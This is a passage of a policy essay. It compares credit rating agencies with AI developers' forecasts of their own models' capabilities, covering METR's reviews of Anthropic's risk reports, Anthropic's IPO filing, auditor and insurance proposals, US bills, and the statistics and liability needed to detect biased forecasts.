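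METR also had a private version of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

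The public statement was therefore accurate as a central estimate, but it omitted how close the estimate was to the threshold. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing about the later assessment, thought the threshold "has already been crossed".

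METR had found a different weakness in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

Readers can't repeat METR's work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. This concern is plausible, since details of how a company trains better models are valuable to its competitors, but it doesn't obviously apply to every redaction, and outsiders can't tell which ones it does apply to. The redacted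 material includes forecasts for future models, the sort of evidence on which Anthropic based its November decision.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledges that several AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future by criticising redactions. It published the criticism anyway, which is some evidence of independence.

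### A forecast in a securities filing

Most of Anthropic's safety statements carry little legal risk, but its S-1 is a registration statement and so falls under Section 11. Rating agencies avoided liability under that provision by refusing to be named as experts. Investors who sue over a misstatement don't have to prove that Anthropic meant to mislead them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by proving that they took reasonable care, but the company can't. Section 11 applies to the filing as it stood when it took effect, so wording that Anthropic removed from earlier drafts wouldn't count.

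The safe harbour for forward-looking statements doesn't cover initial public offerings. Congress excluded them when it created the safe harbour in 1995, long before Dodd-Frank excluded credit ratings too. A company selling shares for the first time has no record as a public company and has an obvious reason to be optimistic. Anthropic could still argue that its warnings were specific enough to make reliance on a forecast unreasonable, because courts accepted that defence before the 1995 statute and still do.

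Anthropic priced its offering of 825 million shares at $83 each in November 2026, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. If the price had fallen to $63 when investors sued, they could claim damages of up to $20 a share, or $16.5 billion on the whole offering. Anthropic could reduce that by proving that something other than what investors sued over had caused part of the fall.

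Legal risk probably explains some of the changes to the filing. American courts have allowed suits over warnings that something "may" happen when it already had. The October version warned that Anthropic might miss an acceleration when it had already missed one, and the November version corrected this. Readers thus learned something about Anthropic's forecasting that they might not have learned from a voluntary report.

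The statement about the threshold would be much harder to challenge in court. Anthropic's expectation is an opinion, so under *Omnicare* investors would have to show that the company didn't believe it or had left out important facts about its basis. METR's published reviews might help, because they contain specific figures from private documents. But a court would have little to test in a forecast with no date or number.

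It is also unclear whether Anthropic would be tempted to overstate or understate its forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan. On that reading, a forecast of rapid acceleration is both a safety warning and a selling point. Investors could sue if Anthropic overstated the acceleration and its shares fell, or if it hid a danger that later hurt the company.

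Only investors can sue under Section 11, so someone harmed by a model that turned out more capable than Anthropic had predicted couldn't use it, even if the forecast had been careless. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about risks to everyone else. Section 11 claims also expire no later than three years after the offering, which may be before some forecasts about future models can be checked.

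### How past forecasts turned out

There is no regular public record of developers' capability forecasts and their outcomes. A few forecasts can be checked, and the best concern narrow measures.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is the clearest example. Before training finished, the company predicted how well the model would solve a set of programming problems, using results from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing. It sorted most of the problems into six groups by difficulty, and its predictions were fairly accurate except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. OpenAI also warned that some abilities were still hard to predict. On one reasoning task, for example, earlier models had got worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. The report shows that a developer can make a precise forecast and publish the result, including where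 the forecast was wrong. But OpenAI chose which forecast to publish, and writing short programs is a very different task from helping to build a weapon.

Forecasts about dangerous capabilities are looser. In June 2025 OpenAI said it expected its coming models to reach the "High" level for biology in its safety policy. The next month it released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model had reached that level. The classification therefore doesn't show that the forecast was correct. OpenAI also judged the outcome of its own forecast, and could have made it come true just by being cautious.

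Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, including systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields. That date has almost arrived. People will probably disagree about whether the forecast was right, because Anthropic didn't specify how to test it or who would judge the result.

Outsiders haven't necessarily made better forecasts. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR now considers 1.3 times the low end of the plausible range. If independent experts also guessed too low, a developer's low forecast isn't in itself evidence of bias.

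Anthropic already has better material for a track record. It showed METR its forecasts of a future model's metrics, and once that model is finished, anyone with both the forecasts and the actual results could see how far off the forecasts were. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing the forecasts.

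## How far the rating-agency evidence applies to AI developers' forecasts

Several writers on AI policy cite the credit rating agencies as a warning. Most of them are concerned with outside auditors whom AI developers would choose and pay. Such an auditor would be in much the same position as S&P, but a developer that forecasts its own model's capabilities is more like a company that grades its own bonds. The research on ratings is therefore a better guide to hired auditors than to developers' forecasts.

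### Comparisons between rating agencies and AI auditors

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes a market in private regulation. A government would decide what outcomes it wanted, license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and has since moved to Anthropic, so the proposal comes partly from the industry it would regulate.

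Clark and Hadfield treat the rating agencies as a cautionary tale, but they blame how the government ran the system rather than private ratings as such. The SEC gave a few firms official status without supervising them, and shielded them from lawsuits. Two firms dominated the market, and so many rules relied on their ratings that the SEC couldn't credibly threaten to withdraw their status.

The rating-agency record supports this diagnosis better on oversight than on competition. Clark and Hadfield want the government to protect competition between private regulators, by limiting market shares if necessary. But Becker and Milbourn found that corporate ratings predicted default less well where Fitch had gained market share, and S&P won back business in commercial mortgage securities by rating more generously than its rivals. Clark and Hadfield themselves cite the S&P case as evidence of what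 happens under weak oversight.

Their answer is that private regulators would compete on cost but not on quality, because the government would measure the results. This could work for self-driving cars, whose accidents anybody can count, but it is much harder for rare disasters. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), a later version of the proposal, takes the example of models that might help somebody make a biological weapon. The government would appoint experts to judge whether a testing company's work "warrants high confidence" that a model is safe from such misuse. It would then be relying on another expert judgement instead of a measured outcome, and would need experts good enough to make that judgement.

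The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks this problem is fatal. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he argues that an auditor who depends on developers for repeat business will grade leniently, and that a developer will choose the most lenient one. A government would need expertise to identify lax auditors and revoke their licences, and with that expertise it would have less reason to use private auditors at all.

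*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) favours private auditors but recommends safeguards against conflicts of interest. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for a body that would audit the auditors. Weil is one of its many contributors, who don't necessarily endorse all of it. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, now runs a nonprofit institute that promotes such audits. Fortune (2026) reports that the institute's funders include an AI insurance company, which could gain if audits became common.

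Governments could also do the most sensitive work themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looked at nine auditing regimes and found that public bodies were more involved where the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and outsiders could suffer serious harm. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of AI models, which might require hundreds of staff in a large jurisdiction. But the study didn't compare how well the audits worked, so it can't show that public auditors would be more accurate.

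### Bills in Congress and the states

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. This would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July, and it went to two House committees that day.

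The IVO would send a report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. A bond issuer can see a rating privately and decide not to publish it, but a developer couldn't keep an IVO's report from the department. The developer could still ask several IVOs for their views before hiring one.

Somewhat smaller developers would need a yearly audit, and the bill forbids them from tying the auditor's pay to the result. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, a fixed fee removes the incentive to lie about a single rating but not the wish to keep a client. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $5 million a year from a developer for ten years, and a harsh report makes the developer 20 percentage points more likely to leave. The report would then cost the auditor $10 million in expected income, even though this year's fee is safe.

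IVOs would also have few clients. If only five developers were large enough to need one, an IVO that worked for all five and had no other business would earn an average of 20% of its income from each, twice the share that the SEC allows a rating agency to earn from one client. Clark and Hadfield concede that a competitive market in regulators is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI.

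The bill's penalties create the opposite incentive. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That provision does not penalise needless warnings. An IVO would therefore have reason to warn too often if it feared the department more than losing its client, and too rarely if it feared losing its client more.

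Private lawsuits would add almost no pressure. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. A victim would need clear and convincing evidence of that misconduct, and couldn't demand the IVO's documents until the court had ruled on any motion to dismiss. Investors faced a similar obstacle when they sued rating agencies. Congress tried to make those suits easier in 2010, whereas this bill would make suits against IVOs harder from the start.

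One clause of the bill comes close to requiring an outside capability forecast. A large developer would have to publish how it uses a third party to assess the risk that a model will exceed danger thresholds. But the developer would set those thresholds, and the bill doesn't require the assessment to include a probability or to be compared later with what happened.

California has already passed a verification law, though it is much weaker than the one first proposed. The early version of SB 813 offered developers protection from lawsuits in return for certification. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "civil immunity". The successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describe a slightly weaker protection, a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut.

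Weil objected that such a shield would encourage developers to do only what earned the certificate, and wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed. But the legislature passed a version without the shield in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to hire an IVO. Those that do may pay the going rate but may not tie the payment to the result. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The state has until January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs.

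Each Californian IVO must report every year on its methods and on changes in its funding, but not on how its past assessments turned out. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that decided an earlier favourable finding no longer held would have to tell the department within seven days. This is equivalent to a downgrade, and a list of such reversals would be a useful track record. But the bill requires developers to publish only the regular reports, not the reversals.

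Connecticut's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers for a pilot programme, and a research institute must evaluate the results, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's official analysis (2026). BABL AI, an audit firm, notes that the pilot begins in July 2027. The pilot covers compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, so it may show more about whether developers shop for lenient verifiers than about whether anyone can foresee dangerous capabilities.

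### The supporters' replies

*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, describes competing, expert-led organisations that check whether AI systems meet government standards. Fathom says the government would keep these verifiers honest by setting the standards and licensing the firms.

Rating agencies also had to register with the government, but Congress forbade the SEC to regulate the methods behind ratings. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have to approve an IVO's methods before licensing it, and could order another assessment to check the first. The comparison with rating agencies is unfair to the Act in this important respect. The power to order a second assessment partly answers Weil, because a regulator needs fewer experts to check a sample of audits than to do them all. But sampling doesn't reduce the number of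 experts much when there are only five developers to audit.

Clark and Hadfield offer a more hopeful precedent in medical devices. Under one programme, regulators in five countries accept reports from private auditors whom the manufacturers pay, and government staff sometimes attend the audits to check the auditors' work. By August 2018 the programme had 14 auditing organisations and 2,711 participating manufacturers, so an auditor could lose a few clients without serious harm to its business. Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to say whether the programme worked.

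Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical goods for the manufacturers that pay it and has a good reputation. Weil replies that the people burned by a faulty toaster are usually its buyers, so buyers want honest tests, and manufacturers want a mark that buyers trust. A dangerous AI model may harm people who never bought or used it. Credit ratings fall between these cases because bond buyers bear the losses and should want honest ratings, but regulated buyers often wanted a high grade more than an accurate one.

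An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) compares the FRONTIER Act with the independent checks on aircraft, drugs and company accounts. These precedents are weaker than they sound, because public companies pay their own auditors. Clark and Hadfield also cite Boeing as a company that regulators trusted to check too much of its own work.

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, another article by Fathom, published in the Washington Examiner, calls verification an "independent crash test". That is a fair description of testing a finished model, but a developer has to plan its security before there is a model to test.

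### Would insurers forecast better?

Weil proposes instead to make AI developers buy liability insurance. An insurer would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk, and would lose the client if it overestimated it. Weil notes that UL itself began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned.

This is an improvement on an auditor who loses nothing by being wrong, but it works only for harms that an insurer can pay for. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion, and an AI disaster costing $1 trillion has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer can't lose more than $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year. It therefore has reason to price only 1% of the risk. Weil recognises this limit and would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and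 keep public oversight of the most extreme risks.

Insurers may also lack the information they need. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such information. Weil answers that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses, and that they could charge secretive developers more.

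American life insurers invest their own money in private credit but still have a reason to prefer generous ratings. An AI insurer might likewise prefer a low estimate of risk if that estimate determined its capital requirement.

Trout (2024) proposes relying less on the developer's view. Developers would pay a compulsory fee for each large training run, based on independent experts' estimates of the risk. This would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but forecasting would still be difficult. METR's staff, for example, hadn't expected the acceleration they later found at Anthropic.

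### Where the comparison breaks down

Replacing a hired auditor with the developer itself changes almost every part of the comparison.

| | Rating agency | Auditor hired by an AI developer | Developer forecasting its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | A client's debt | A client's models and safeguards | Its own model |
| Loses if it is too strict | A client | A client, perhaps one of very few | Time and money on its own product |
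| Influence over the outcome | Small | Small, through recommended fixes | Large |
| Number of forecasts | Often thousands | A handful of clients | A handful |
| Who discovers the outcome | The public, usually | The auditor and the developer | Often only the developer |

The studies of who pays for ratings cover only agencies that are separate from the borrower. S&P's ratings rose when it began charging issuers, and an AI developer has a more direct interest in its own forecast than S&P had in any bond. It seems reasonable to expect at least as much bias from developers, but this is an inference by analogy. No study has measured the bias of a forecaster in the developer's position against a suitable comparison.

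Clark and Hadfield's account of Boeing is a closer match. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let aircraft makers select and manage the employees who certified aircraft on its behalf. Boeing staff had noticed problems with the 737 MAX's software, but their managers reportedly discouraged them from raising the issue. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019. A government audit had already found that an inspector responsible for nearly 400 people doing the FAA's work had reviewed only nine of them in a year. Clark and Hadfield chose this case because it went wrong, so it can't show how often self-certification fails.

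The ratings research also gives a reason to listen to developers. Bonsall found that issuer-paid agencies predicted defaults better than investor-paid ones, probably because issuers shared private information with the agencies they paid. A developer knows more than anyone else about its training plans and unreleased models. Its forecast could therefore be both better informed and more biased than an outsider's, and a regulator that ignored it to avoid the bias would also lose the information.

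The direction of the bias is less certain for developers' forecasts than it was for mortgage ratings. An issuer almost always wants a higher grade, but a developer may want regulators to expect a modest model, which would bring fewer duties, and investors to expect a powerful one. The motive to impress investors could easily be stronger. Anthropic's share offering was worth about $68 billion, so a forecast that raised the price by 1% would have brought in another $685 million.

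A regulator could use this conflict by requiring a developer to give regulators and investors the same forecast, with the same date and probability. Exaggerating in either direction would then hurt the developer with one of those audiences. The two motives might not cancel out, though, and nothing in the history of credit ratings tests the idea.

### Forecasters who can change the result

A rating agency has little control over whether a borrower defaults, although a downgrade can raise a weak company's interest costs and push it closer to bankruptcy. An AI developer has more control over the models it makes forecasts about, because it chooses what data to train on, how long to train and when to stop.

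Some of this influence is useful. If a developer has predicted that its next model won't be able to help with biological weapons, it might remove dangerous material from the training data to make the prediction come true. The forecast would then be partly a promise, and the public would be safer. A regulator would learn less about the developer's forecasting skill from the result, but that hardly matters if the model is harmless.

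A developer can also make a forecast look accurate by not testing thoroughly for the dangerous ability. Models often do better with more attempts, better tools or extra training for the task, so a weak test may miss an ability that a determined user would find. Defaults are harder to overlook because lenders notice when they aren't paid.

Auditors might be more useful for deciding whether a finished model has crossed the threshold than for forecasting whether it will, which could be left to the developer. Today's auditors could do this only in part. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and at the highest an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They think the top two levels aren't yet feasible and place the best current practice at the lowest.

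### Twenty forecasts

A useful track record needs many forecasts. Even Egan-Jones, with more than a thousand ratings in one table, had too few AAA ratings for anyone to judge how accurate they were. An AI developer might make only a few forecasts a year about dangerous abilities.

Suppose a developer makes 20 forecasts, each giving a 10% chance that a model will cross some danger threshold, when the true chance is 25%. Judging by S&P's ten-year default rates, this error is nearly as bad as rating a group of B companies BB. If the crossings are independent, the expected number is five, compared with two if the forecasts were accurate. A test that flags any developer with five or more crossings would wrongly flag 4% of developers whose 10% forecasts were accurate, but would catch only 59% of those who understated the risk this much.

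| Forecasts | Crossings needed to flag the developer | Honest forecaster wrongly flagged | Biased forecaster caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, independent | 4 | 3% | 35% |
| 20, independent | 5 | 4% | 59% |
| 100, independent | 16 | 4% | 99% |
| 20, in four groups of five that cross together | 10 | 5% | 26% |

The test works very well with 100 forecasts, but a developer that made four a year would need 25 years to produce them. By then the first few would matter little. Regulators could combine the records of five developers and reach 100 forecasts in five years. That might reveal a bias across the industry, but it would not show which developer was responsible.

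The table's last row is probably the most realistic. A model that improves sharply at writing software may cross several thresholds at once, just as a housing slump hit many mortgage pools together. The 20 forecasts then carry little more information than four. If the regulator kept the original limit of five crossings, it would wrongly accuse an honest forecaster 34% of the time.

Weak testing makes detection harder still. If the developer's tests reveal only 60% of real crossings, a true rate of 25% looks like 15%. The chance of catching the developer over 20 independent forecasts drops from 59% to 17%.

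Regulators could detect biased forecasts more easily if developers predicted test scores rather than whether a model will cross a danger threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80 points, and a developer predicts that each of 20 models will score about 67, with a standard deviation of 10. That implies about a 10% chance that any one model will reach 80. If the models really average 73, the chance is about 24%. A regulator that flagged developers whose models beat their forecasts by an average of four points or more would wrongly accuse about 4% of honest forecasters, but would catch this developer 81% of the time, because scores below the threshold, such as 79, also count as evidence. OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4 show that a developer can make numerical forecasts like these, at least for simple programming problems.

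These percentages follow from the assumptions, whether or not AI developers resemble rating agencies. But predicting whether anyone would act on a bad record relies on that analogy. Bai found that issuers kept hiring agencies with poor records, and a business choosing an AI model has even less reason to care whether the developer predicted the model's abilities correctly. A regulator would probably have to act on the record instead, for instance by requiring wider safety margins from developers whose forecasts had been too low.

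A public score would be a weak deterrent without such consequences. Under the squared scoring rule, a forecaster that believes the probability is 25% but reports 10% should expect to worsen its score by 0.15², or 0.0225 points. If the lower number let a developer avoid $200 million in extra security and delay, each point would have to be worth about $8.9 billion to the developer to offset that saving.

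### Liability for a forecast

Lawsuits and fines could impose larger consequences, but the wrong penalty would replace one bias with another. As with a rating agency, how readily a developer warns depends on how much it would lose from a needless warning, say $200 million, and how much it would lose from a missed one.

| Penalty for failing to warn | Developer warns when the chance of danger exceeds |
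|---|---|
| $1 million | 99.5% |
| $90 million | 69% |
| $5 billion | 4% |

The FRONTIER Act, like California's SB 53, sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. Under the federal bill, each day would count as a separate violation, so one lasting 90 days could cost $90 million. Even a fine that large would not be enough to make this developer disclose a danger it thought more likely than not. The bill also has a good-faith exception like SB 53's, so a developer with a plausible explanation might face no penalty.

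The developer would over-warn only if penalties were much larger, such as damages after a serious accident. The chance of having to pay also matters. If the developer thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of losing in court, a $5 billion penalty has an expected cost of $500 million, and it warns only when it puts the risk above 29%, rather than above 4% if it were certain to pay.

Dimitrov et al. and deHaan disagree about whether rating agencies began to over-warn. Even if they did, needless warnings cost agencies and developers different amounts. An agency that wrongly downgrades a company may lose a client, but the company pays the extra interest. A developer that wrongly predicts that its model will be dangerous bears the cost of the delay itself. Developers should therefore be less inclined than agencies to over-warn, provided that a warning obliges them to do something expensive. If it doesn't,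 an alarming forecast costs them little and may even impress investors.

Developers are more likely to respond to liability by making vague forecasts, which avoid both the penalty and the drawbacks of issuing a warning. If a developer says only that it "may" soon reach a threshold, without giving a date or probability, nobody can prove it wrong. Anthropic's securities filing was vague in this way, but liability may not have been the reason, because the company's voluntary reports were also imprecise.

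A rule could require forecasts to include a number and a date. It would also have to discourage developers from answering 50% to everything. The squared scoring rule does this, because a forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance of happening expects to lose an average of 0.09 points by reporting 10%, but 0.25 points by reporting 50%.

If liability applied only to voluntary forecasts, some developers might stop publishing them. In 2010 the rating agencies refused to let issuers quote them as experts, and the SEC backed down within a day. This is direct evidence that forecasters may withdraw when they are liable only if they consent and can keep their income without consenting. A developer is in much the same position, since it can stop publishing voluntary forecasts and still sell its models.

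A developer would have more to lose by refusing to forecast if it couldn't train or release a model without one. The law could also treat silence as a forecast of high capability and apply the strictest safeguards, so that refusing would never be the least burdensome choice. The large rating agencies kept rating European debt under a liability law that was weak but that they couldn't opt out of, although the comparison with AI is only an analogy. The SEC's retreat suggests that such a rule might not be enforced. If a few developers all refused to forecast, the government would have to hold back models that businesses, and perhaps its own agencies, were waiting to use.
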